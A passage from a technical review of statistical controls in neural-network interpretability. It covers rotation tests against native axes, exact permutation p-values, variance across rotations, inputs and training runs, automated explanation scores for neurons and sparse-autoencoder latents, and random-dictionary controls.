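Most of these tests score one coordinate at a time, so they can miss a group of units that is special even though no single unit in it is. *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (Freedman and Mulligan, 2025) used a statistic that covers both single units and groups.

They trained networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 4 to 32 units, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For each input point, they calculated the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each hidden unit responds to a small change in each input. The determinant of a two-by-two block of this table, called a minor, describes how two units respond jointly to two inputs. Its size is the area that the two units' responses cover when the two inputs vary, and it is zero if the units respond in proportion to each other. Three-by-three minors measure volumes in the same way.

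The random rotation ratio is the largest minor divided by the average largest minor after random rotations of the hidden axes. Freedman and Mulligan used 400 rotations and averaged the ratio over 1,000 input points. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared minors for any set of inputs, so a high ratio means a few groups of units account for an unusually large share of the response.

A test based on single entries can miss this. Suppose only two of four hidden units respond to two inputs. The first responds to their sum, with weights of 0.71 and 0.71, and the second to their difference, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. The largest entry is 0.71, but after a random rotation it averages at least 0.78, so the ratio for single entries is below 1. The largest two-by-two minor is 1, the highest possible value, and nearly every rotation lowers it, so the ratio for pairs is above 1. The two units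 together occupy a special plane, even though each responds to both inputs.

Freedman and Mulligan calibrated the ratio on artificial Jacobians with seven hidden units.

| Jacobian | Single entries | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input affects exactly one unit | 1.483 | 1.803 | 2.607 |
| Random Gaussian entries | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.841 |
| Random uniform entries | 0.768 | 0.958 | 0.955 |

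The random Jacobians show that 1 is only a rough reference point for this statistic, so Freedman and Mulligan divided each trained network's ratio by its value before training. They compared networks trained on three tasks: a product of three sine waves, a linear function, and random numbers that the network could not learn. For single entries, the result was close to 1 for all three tasks, and only for pairs and triples was it noticeably higher in the networks trained on the product of sine waves. Another of their measures did distinguish these networks at the level of single units. Training on the product of sine waves made hidden units more likely to barely respond to any of the three inputs at a given point.

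The linear task serves as a control. Its networks also used GELU and the Adam optimiser, and they fitted their target perfectly, but their ratios stayed close to the values before training. In these small networks, an elementwise function and Adam were therefore not enough to produce the group structure. It appeared when the network had to learn a function that it could not represent without the nonlinearity.

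## How many rotations, directions, units and models to use

The measured gap between native and random directions is an estimate that would change with different rotations, units, inputs, training runs or graders. Using many of one does not make up for using few of another.

### Five sources of variation

| Source | How to measure its effect | What a small effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation drawn | Draw more rotations | The random baseline is accurate for this network |
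| Units scored | Score more units, or all of them | The result covers the layer and not only the sample |
| Inputs | Resample or replace them | The result holds for other inputs of the same kind |
| Trained model | Train again from a new seed | The result holds for the training method |
| Grader | Grade again, or use another grader | The result does not depend on one set of judgements |

A random control has to be repeated to show how much it varies. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares removing selected attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, with removing random heads from the same layers. The original control used one random draw, and a later check added eight. The results of these draws had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points in the language model OLMo 1B. In OLMoE 1B-7B, the standard deviation was 3.49 points and the results spanned about 12 points.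 In Pythia 1B, the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws if the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and accepts a single draw if the control stays near the baseline. However, a single draw may land near the baseline by chance.

The number of inputs can matter more than the number of rotations. De Varda and colleagues tested their matched units on a fifth of 627 sentences, or about 125. A single weak correlation measured on 125 sentences has a standard error of about 0.09, four times the gap they found between models. They could detect the gap because they averaged over hundreds of units and used the same sentences for both bases, which cancels much of the error. One can measure the remaining error by resampling the inputs and recalculating the gap. If sentences come from the same passage, one should resample whole passages.

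Graders add both random error and bias. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade explanations of 200 latents in a single run, but repeated its other measurements with three seeds. The grader classified 100 text sequences per latent, so an accuracy of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03 for one latent. Averaging over 200 latents makes this error negligible but does not remove a grader's general leniency. That leniency largely cancels in the native-random gap if the same grader scores both kinds of unit without being told which is which.

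### Why averages are stable and extremes are not

The table shows how closely the axes of a random basis match one particular direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Score of the basis | Mean over rotations | Standard deviation between rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
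| Largest cosine | 0.073 | 0.007 |

The mean squared cosine never varies, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 in every basis. The mean absolute cosine varies by less than 1%, because high and low values among the 2,304 axes balance out. The largest cosine depends on a single axis and varies by about 9%.

The first row also shows why the axes under one rotation are not independent trials. If one axis captures more of the target direction, the rest must capture less. The axes also share one network and one set of inputs, so an unusual input can shift many of their scores at once. Each rotation therefore gives one value of a layer-wide score, however many units the layer has.

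Counts above a threshold fall between these cases. If few axes pass, and almost independently of one another, a count with an expected value of k has a standard deviation of about √k. For the 18 concepts that matched the random basis in Bau's AlexNet experiment, this is about 4, so the random choice of rotation could not explain the fall from 72 to 18. But if a random basis contains one passing axis on average, about 37% of rotations contain none and 26% contain two or more. The ratio of native to random detectors then means little unless one averages over many rotations.

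### P-values from random draws

Suppose that b of m random rotations score at least as well as the native basis. If the native basis is just another random one, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 bases. The probability that at most b rotations score as well as it does is therefore

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why it is wrong to use the intuitive p-value b/m, the fraction of the m random rotations that give a result at least as extreme as the original basis. With ten rotations, an original basis that is no different from a random one will still give a more extreme result than all ten one time in 11. The formula b/m then gives a p-value of zero, although the correct value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

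| Random rotations | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 39 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The two-sided version doubles the smaller of the two tail probabilities. It is appropriate when features might avoid the axes as well as align with them, as they did in the toy networks with low dropout rates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in the field, notes that such a test is valid for any number of draws, and that the number only limits how small the p-value can be. Rotating stored activations takes little compute, so 999 draws are often practical. They take much more compute or money if each draw requires retraining a network or paying a grader.

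With few draws, researchers sometimes base the cut-off on the mean and standard deviation of the random scores instead. For the kurtosis of their regression weights, de Varda and colleagues used the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations of ten rotations. If the scores were Gaussian with a known mean and standard deviation, a random basis would exceed this cut-off 2.5% of the time. When both are estimated from ten Gaussian scores, the rate is 4.7%. This is because the difference between a new score and the mean of the ten, divided by their standard deviation and by √(1 + 1/10), follows Student's t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, and the cut-off corresponds to a t-value of 1.96/√1.1, or 1.87. A multiplier of 2.37 would restore the 2.5% rate.

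This hardly affects de Varda and colleagues' main conclusion, since the native kurtosis was above the random range in all 12 models. It matters more for individual layers, because one in 21 layers would pass by chance. The cut-off also works poorly for a maximum, whose distribution has a long right tail. Even when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, a maximum exceeds the cut-off about 4% of the time.

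### What makes a rotation test exact

Statisticians have long used rotations in significance tests. Koning and Hemerik (2022), in *Faster Exact Permutation Testing*, group rotation tests with tests that shuffle observations or flip their signs. Each compares the data with transformed copies and relies on a null hypothesis under which the transformations leave the data's distribution unchanged.

In *Exact testing with random permutations*, Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove that a random sample of transformations is enough under two further conditions. First, the transformations must form a group, meaning that the set includes leaving the data unchanged, and that reversing any transformation or combining any two gives another in the set. Rotations form a group, but fractional rotations with a fixed power such as 0.5 do not, so their scores cannot give an exact p-value. Second, the original data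 must count as one of the draws, which is why 1 is added to b and m. They also stress that the transformed copies are independent only given the data. The spread between rotations therefore does not measure how the score would change with new inputs or a new network.

In *A Rotation Test to Verify Latent Structure*, Perry and Owen (2010) applied a rotation test to the activity of 8,932 genes in 16 tissues from up to 40 mice. After removing the effects of age and sex, they tested whether an unmeasured variable still divided the mice. In the cerebellum, the mice fell into two groups, and the p-value was 0.001, the smallest their number of rotations allowed.

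The test uses a rotation to mix the rows of the table (mice), not the columns (genes). It is exact if the rows are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, because the mixed rows then have the same distribution as the originals, however the genes are correlated. The test cannot detect a hidden variable that is Gaussian, since such a variable only changes the correlations between genes. A low p-value may mean only that the noise is not Gaussian.

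The choice of statistic mattered too. One of Perry and Owen's statistics rises when the mice form two clusters and falls when there are outliers. The hippocampus data had both, and their effects cancelled out, giving a p-value of 0.586. A second statistic, which responds to any departure from a Gaussian shape, gave a p-value below 0.001.

A test of native axes rotates the columns, so it needs a different justification. Suppose training determines the geometry of a representation but its orientation is random. The activation table is then X = ZU, where Z is any table and U is a uniformly random rotation independent of Z. Rotating X again gives ZUQᵀ. Since UQᵀ is also uniformly random, the new table has the same distribution as X. The test is therefore exact for any Z, even if the activations are anisotropic, heavy-tailed or correlated.

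By the symmetry argument, this null hypothesis is true if no operation in the space acts on single coordinates, the initial weights are independent Gaussians of equal variance, and the optimiser is plain gradient descent. ReLU and Adam break the symmetry. In layers they affect, a sensitive enough score will reject the null hypothesis whether or not the units are useful, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value.

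Preparing the data can also make the test inexact. Standardising gives every native unit a variance of 1, but axes rotated afterwards have unequal variances, so the native basis would differ from rotated ones even if its axes were arbitrary. The version of whitening that stays closest to the native axes avoids this, because rotating before or after it gives the same result. To check a whole procedure, one can rotate the raw activations, treat the result as the native basis and run the test on it. Over several such trials, the average gap should be close to zero.

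### Searching many units or directions

Testing every unit separately requires far more draws than testing a layer-wide score. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none with a real effect, each tested with 1,000 permutations. The formula b/m would give a p-value of exactly zero for about 30 of them, and no correction for multiple tests could remove these false positives. The correct formula never gives zero, but its smallest possible p-value may be too large to remain significant after correction. For 4,096 units, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual 0.05 threshold to about 0.000012, and reaching a p-value that small takes at least 81,919 draws.

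A more efficient test compares the best native unit with the best axis of each random basis. Because each rotation repeats the whole search, 19 rotations are enough for a p-value of 0.05. The test shows whether the best unit is better than the best axis found by searching a random basis, but not how many other units are special.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because they tested many voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons, some voxels appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces this error using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Several of the many combinations of layer and principal component correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05.

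The best result also improves with the number of directions searched. SAE dictionaries are much larger than the native basis, and the one that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If all of them were random, their cosines with a given target would have a standard deviation of 0.021, but the closest would have a cosine of about 0.09. The closest axis in a random basis of 2,304 would have a cosine of about 0.07. Comparing the best latent with the best unit would therefore favour the dictionary even if both sets were random.

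Korznikov and colleagues use a bound that gives a rough significance threshold. The probability that one random direction in n dimensions has a cosine of at least τ with the target is at most exp(−nτ²/2). Multiplying this by 73,728, the number of directions, bounds the probability that at least one of them comes this close. That bound falls below 5% when τ is about 0.11. For a single direction chosen in advance, a cosine of 0.034 would be enough. A baseline for the maximum should therefore use as many random directions as the method under test searches. The same applies to other scores, since some latents in a large dictionary will match a labelled concept by chance.

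### Sampling rare units

Grading every unit in a layer often takes too much work, so researchers grade a random sample. If 2% of units are interpretable, the probability that a sample of 150 contains none of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The probability rises to about 15% if the share is 1.3%, which is the share of GPT2-medium neurons that Gurnee and colleagues called universal. For a 95% chance of including at least one interpretable unit, a sample needs about 3/p units, where p is the fraction of units that are interpretable.

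Finding one interpretable unit is not enough to show that units differ from random directions. If 2% of units are interpretable, a sample of 150 contains three on average. If a sample of 150 random directions contains none, the difference could easily be luck, because three interpretable items distributed at random over the two samples would all land in the sample of units about 12% of the time.

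An average score is no better at detecting such a small group. If 2% of native units score 0.5 higher than random directions and the rest score the same, the mean gap is 0.01. If scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the means of two samples of 150 has a standard error of about 0.012, which is larger than the gap. Researchers can use a score that is quick to compute to select promising units from the whole layer and grade only those, as long as they apply the same selection to as many random directions as the layer has units.

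### Why more rotations do not replace more training runs

If a claim concerns one trained network, such as whether its units are worth inspecting, it is enough to test that network thoroughly. A claim about an architecture or a training method covers all the networks it could produce, so each training run supplies one observation. With M networks and R rotations of each, the variance of the mean gap is approximately

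σ_M²/M + σ_R²/(MR),

where σ_M is the standard deviation of the true gap between networks and σ_R is the standard deviation between rotations of one network. More rotations reduce only the second term.

De Varda and colleagues' confidence interval for the gap between models implies a standard deviation of about 0.009 across pairs of models. The table uses this value for σ_M and assumes 0.002 for σ_R.

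| Networks | Rotations of each | Standard error of the mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0090 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.0026 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.0026 |
| 48 | 10 | 0.0013 |

Ten rotations per network are plenty here, although they would be too few for a significance test on any one network.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that a single run can be misleading. The researchers had compared ways of fine-tuning a language model using one run of each. When they repeated a recipe with new seeds on the same data and benchmark, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show. Some of the differences they had reported were too small to distinguish from this noise.

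A few runs can be enough if the effect is large. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares a new language model design with three others, each trained with three seeds. With only three values, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The new design still had a significantly lower loss than the other three, because the differences were large relative to the variation between seeds.

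The noise must also be measured in the same setting as the result it is compared with. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures how much activations differ between repeated training runs and warns against applying this baseline to other settings. The paper's baseline comes from repeating one kind of training on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper does not apply it to a public model trained at a larger scale and with a different method, and reports that model's changes without a significance test.

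De Varda and colleagues treat the model as the unit of analysis, averaging over rotations and layers before testing whether the gap is positive across models. In a two-sided signed-rank test, the smallest possible p-value for M models is 2/2ᴹ. If the gap has the same sign in every model, the p-value is 0.06 with five models and 0.03 with six. Their 12 models gave a p-value of 0.0005, but they come from only six families, and models in one family often share training data and design choices. If each family counted once, the result for the brain data, where every gap was positive, would have a p-value of 0.03, which is still significant.

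### Reporting the size of the gap

Because layer-wide averages vary so little between rotations, even a trivial gap can be highly significant. If the average score has a standard deviation of 0.0005 across rotations, a gap of 0.005 is ten standard deviations. This ratio is not a useful effect size. The standard deviation usually shrinks as the layer gets wider, so two layers with equally special units could get very different values.

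A report is more informative if it gives the native score, the mean random score and their difference on the score's original scale, with a confidence interval across models. It should also state the numbers of rotations, units, inputs and models, so that readers can tell which kinds of variation the interval includes.

Reporting the share of native units that score above the 99th percentile of randomly rotated axes can show whether a gap comes from a few units or from many. A share of 5%, for example, would suggest a small group of unusual units.

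## Random directions against neurons and learned features in explanation scores

An automated interpretability score measures how well a written explanation of a unit predicts when the unit is active. Language models write the explanation and make the predictions, so researchers can score thousands of units without human judges. They can also score random directions this way, which quantifies the comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made by eye.

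### From top activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used it to compare SAE latents with other directions. Their version has four steps:

1. Run 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each through the model, record the unit's activation on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
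2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 together with the activations, and ask it to explain when the unit is active.
3. Give only the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these have high activations and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

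The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the explanation is useless. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to use only random fragments, but ten fragments contain just 640 tokens. A random sample that small would rarely include the strongest activations of a rarely active unit, so they use the mixture, which they call top-and-random scoring.

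A unit may score low because the explainer wrote a poor explanation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the original work, reports that more capable models wrote better explanations, but even GPT-4's were worse than people's. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two kinds of unit under the same explainer than for deciding whether a unit has a meaning.

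### Neurons, random directions and optimised directions in GPT-2

Bills and colleagues made such a comparison in the second-to-last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons.

| Directions | Mean top-and-random score |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.061 |
| Neurons | 0.147 |
| Directions optimised for explainability | 0.718 |

The neurons scored more than twice as high as random directions, but both scores are low. Part of the gap may also come from the neurons' activation function, GELU, which makes their activity mostly one-sided. Activity along a random direction is two-sided, as in the calculation for ReLU outputs.

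The search for optimised directions started from random ones and alternated between two steps, as summarised in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. The first step obtained an explanation of the current direction. The second adjusted the direction to raise the correlation between its activity and the predictions made from that explanation.

The high score shows that the neurons are not the most explainable directions in the layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the optimised directions. With 3,072 adjustable weights, the second step resembles training a linear probe for whatever the explanation describes, and a probe can often find a concept that the network does not treat as a unit. The comparison is also between directions found by a search and average neurons. One could measure how much the search itself contributes by optimising directions to fit explanations written for unrelated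 units.

### SAE latents against four baselines

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. In each layer they scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four baselines: the native basis, random directions, principal components, and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA searches for directions along which the activations are as far from Gaussian as possible.

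The latents had much higher average scores than the baselines in the early layers. But by layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely better than the baselines.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, and that the explanation score may too. Units there may respond to more complex properties or be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the explainer is not shown. Bau Lab notes that the scores of GPT-2's neurons also fall with depth. If the explainer fails on every kind of unit, all the scores approach zero and the gaps between them disappear, however good the directions are.

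They found the native axes of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions. This fits the symmetry argument, but the test could only have detected a fairly large gap. The five latents whose scores they list range from −0.11 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If other units vary as much, the difference between two averages of 150 units each has a standard error of about 0.03. The test would therefore miss a gap as small as the 0.021 that de Varda and colleagues found when matching units between language models.

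### How firing rate affects the score

Differences in firing rate, the share of tokens on which a latent or direction is active, confound the comparison between SAE latents and random directions. Cunningham and colleagues set the negative values of random directions and native axes to zero, which leaves a direction active on about half of all tokens if its values are centred on zero. An SAE latent is active only when its input exceeds a learned threshold, which happens rarely.

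To see how much this can matter, suppose a direction's activation on each token is a standard Gaussian number, plus a fixed amount on the 1% of tokens that contain some concept. Suppose also that the explanation names the concept correctly, so the predictions are 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the correlation between predictions and activations over all tokens.

| Amount the concept adds | All values kept | Negative values set to zero | Threshold set so that 1% of tokens are active |
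|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the threshold raises the score from 0.40 to 0.62 by removing background activity that the explanation could not predict. The direction, the concept and the explanation stay the same. Actual scores would differ because the protocol includes extra fragments with high activations, but these contain the same background activity.

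The first row shows that a threshold can also lower the score. When the concept adds little, only about 9% of its tokens pass the threshold, and most of the active tokens are background. Random directions probably resemble this row more often than the others, since a single concept usually accounts for little of their variation. Giving them a threshold might therefore close little of the gap, though this needs to be tested.

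Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that, because latents are so sparse, the simulation test mostly measures whether an explanation identifies the tokens with nonzero activations. For a random direction without a threshold, the predictions also have to get the strength right on about half of all tokens, which is harder.

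Cunningham and colleagues' data suggest that a unit's score is weakly related to the shape of its activation distribution. Across their residual stream dictionaries, the score correlated with skewness at about 0.2. For kurtosis, they report 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table. These correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a direction that follows one rare concept will also have heavy tails.

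They also recalculated the scores with random fragments only. All the scores fell, but the latents still beat the baselines, especially in early layers, so oversampling high activations does not explain the large gap there. This check does not change the firing rates, however.

### Matching the firing rate

A fairer control gives each random direction the same firing rate as the latent it is compared with:

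1. Measure the share of tokens on which the latent is active, for example 1%.
2. Draw a random direction and project the same activation vectors onto it.
3. Find the value that the projection exceeds on 1% of tokens, subtract it, and set negative results to zero. For Gaussian projections, this value is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.
4. Explain and score the result with the same models and the same rule for choosing fragments.

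A stricter version also replaces the random direction's remaining values with the latent's own, matched by rank. The two units then have identical distributions and differ only in which tokens activate them. Native axes need the same treatment if the comparison includes them.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a related control for principal components and ICA, but not for random directions. On each token, they kept only the K most active directions and set the others to zero, with K equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE of the same width. The difference in sparsity explained at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage.

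The control is good evidence that sparsity alone does not produce high scores, though it matches the firing rate only on average. Principal components have very unequal variances, so unless they are rescaled, the few with the largest variances will be among the top K on most tokens, and those with the smallest almost never will be. Some components would then still be active on far more tokens than a typical latent, and others would be active too rarely to score.

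Bills and colleagues did not match the firing rates of random directions either. The closest existing tests use a different score or keep part of a trained SAE. Bau, Zhou and colleagues gave every axis the same firing rate when they counted concept detectors, and the count still fell sharply after a rotation. Paulo and colleagues used a sparse random dictionary as a baseline for explanations of how a latent changes the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with random components.

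Matching also matters for scores that reward dense activity. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared MLP neurons with SAE latents on several measures, including sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few units.

| Units | Probing score, Gemma-2-2B | Probing score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
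| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All neuron activations | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Transformer with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The trained neurons scored below those of an untrained, random network because only the trained network was limited to ten neurons per token. With no limit on either network, the trained neurons scored higher. Ye and colleagues did not test a rotated basis, so these scores do not show whether the neurons are better than other directions in the same trained layer.

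### Explanations that hold for only one dataset

A high score can also be specific to the text used for scoring. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron often shared a clear pattern within one dataset but a different pattern in another. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons. They attributed this illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations and to the narrow range of sentences in common datasets.

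In the dog-and-cat network, for example, the second rotated axis looks like a dog detector because dogs have a value of 4 and cats a value of 3. In a collection without dogs, its top images would all show cats. The native dog unit is zero for every cat, so removing the dogs would not make it look like a cat detector.

The automated score is based on predictions for fragments that the explainer has not seen, which guards against explanations that fit five examples by luck. But Cunningham and colleagues drew the fragments for writing and scoring explanations from the same collection of web pages, so the score does not test whether an explanation holds for other kinds of text. A more demanding test would be to write explanations from one dataset and score them on another, for both native units and random directions. If scores fell less for the units than for the random directions, that would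 be evidence that the units have a more stable meaning.

The choice of examples within a dataset has a similar effect. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the highest activations were often concise and specific but failed to describe the rest of the unit's activity. Explanations based on examples from the whole range of activations described more of that activity but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

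### Neurons as the parts of circuits

Such scores helped persuade many researchers to study learned latents instead of neurons. Two studies from 2026 argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. Their evidence mostly concerns what units do in the network rather than how well one can explain them.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. In their main task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set every other unit to its average activation. A good circuit should preserve the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing it should eliminate that preference.

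About 200 MLP neurons came close to both goals, so neurons were about as efficient as SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after its second matrix maps the result into residual stream coordinates. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than those built from neurons.

That comparison is the closest the study comes to a rotated baseline, since it expresses the MLP's contribution along axes on which no nonlinear function acts. But unlike a rotation, the second matrix reduces 14,336 neurons to 4,096 coordinates, and can stretch some directions and erase others. Arora and colleagues report no test with randomly rotated neurons.

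Such a test could simply count how many rotated axes a circuit needs and compare that with the number of neurons it needs. For each neuron, their estimate multiplies the difference Δᵢ between its activations on two versions of a sentence by gᵢ, the sensitivity of the verb choice to that neuron. The total for a layer, Σ Δᵢgᵢ, is the dot product of two vectors, so rotating both changes only how the total is divided among the axes.

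Arora and colleagues also changed the activity of single neurons, including one whose automatic description linked it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scaling this neuron's activity could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The effect fits the description, and together they are stronger evidence that the neuron has a meaning than an explanation score alone. Arora and colleagues chose this neuron for its high estimated effect, so the result does not show what a typical neuron does.

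### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstruct their own input. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a high cosine similarity, usually above 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. They found many such latents in 13 public transcoders. The table shows the results for four sizes of Gemma 3, two thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6.

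| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all latent activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Chance cannot explain these matches. Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 10,240 neurons per layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski assign each neuron two reading directions, one for positive and one for negative activity. The best match between a random direction and the resulting 20,480 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. Rotated neurons would also match the latents poorly, because each rotated axis would mix thousands of neurons.

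The transcoder is trained on the MLP's input and output, not its neuron activations, so these matches are strong evidence that the neurons form a privileged basis. They are weaker evidence that neurons have meanings, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts along the neurons and leaves traces of their directions in the function that the transcoder learns. A transcoder could therefore copy a neuron even if the neuron responded to several unrelated things.

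Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that neuron features are the reliable part of a transcoder. They trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds and counted the latents that appeared in both. With one training method and about 260,000 latents, roughly 20,400 recurred, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. With another method, about 67,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 latents in total were neuron features, so most of the recurring latents were not. The claim that only neuron features are stable therefore does not hold for every training method.

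A sorting test compared how coherent the units were. A judge model saw ten text excerpts for each of two units, then decided which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the highest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

The sorting test did not include a random baseline. The first result needs one because almost any direction might do well, as with judging top images by eye. Shabalin and Piotrowski used random directions only in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In that study, they selected neurons and latents with at least 40% of their length in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream, compared with about 6% for a random direction. They did not report a rotated-basis control.

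A difference in firing rate may partly explain the second result. A neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches, so it leaves out many of the neuron's weaker activations. Raising the neuron's threshold until the two are equally active would show how much of the feature's advantage comes from its direction.

Some latents in their transcoders could also serve as an approximate version of the missing random control. In one training method, latents that were not neuron features often stayed near their random starting directions. Their median cosine similarity to those directions was 0.48, and some exceeded 0.8. These latents are sparse because only 64 latents can be active on each token. Scoring the ones that moved least would show how explainable nearly random directions are when they are rarely active.

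## Random dictionaries and untrained networks as controls for sparse autoencoders

An SAE latent can look explainable even if its direction has barely changed from its random initialisation, so a high explainability score alone doesn't show that the SAE has learned anything. Rotating the activations doesn't work as a control, because an SAE can absorb the rotation into its weights. Researchers therefore randomise either part of the SAE or the network that produces the activations.

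| Control | What is random | What training still shapes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated basis | The orientation of the axes | The network | Are the native axes unusual? |
| Frozen SAE | The SAE's encoder or decoder | The network and the rest of the SAE | Does the score depend on what the SAE learned? |
| Untrained network | The network's weights | The SAE | Does the score depend on what the network learned? |

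Of the three controls, only the rotated basis tests whether the network has privileged axes, while the other two test whether SAE scores are evidence of what training found. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence that training found meaningful features, although it may still have found some.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data.

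The comparison covered four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The comparison used two measures. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. Feature recovery is the cosine between each true feature and the closest decoder direction. A cosine above 0.8 is a strict standard here, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.34.

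When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

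A rough calculation shows why good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features. Suppose we approximate a vector by repeatedly choosing the dictionary direction closest to the remainder. If the best cosine at each step is c, each step removes a fraction c² of the remaining squared length, and k steps leave (1 − c²)ᵏ of the original. With c = 0.34 and k = 20, only about 9% remains. A dictionary of random directions could therefore reconstruct almost any vector in this space well, given a good enough search.

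The low recovery rates in the realistic version seem less worrying if we weight features by how often they occur. In this set-up, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. The rarest feature may appear only once in about 300,000 inputs. Counting all features equally is reasonable if rare ones matter, but an SAE that misses most of the rare features can still capture most of the feature activity in the data.

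TopK's success also depended on the simple data. On real activations, its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one, as with other types of SAE.

### Freezing half of a sparse autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent writes along a fixed random direction, and training shapes only the encoder and biases.
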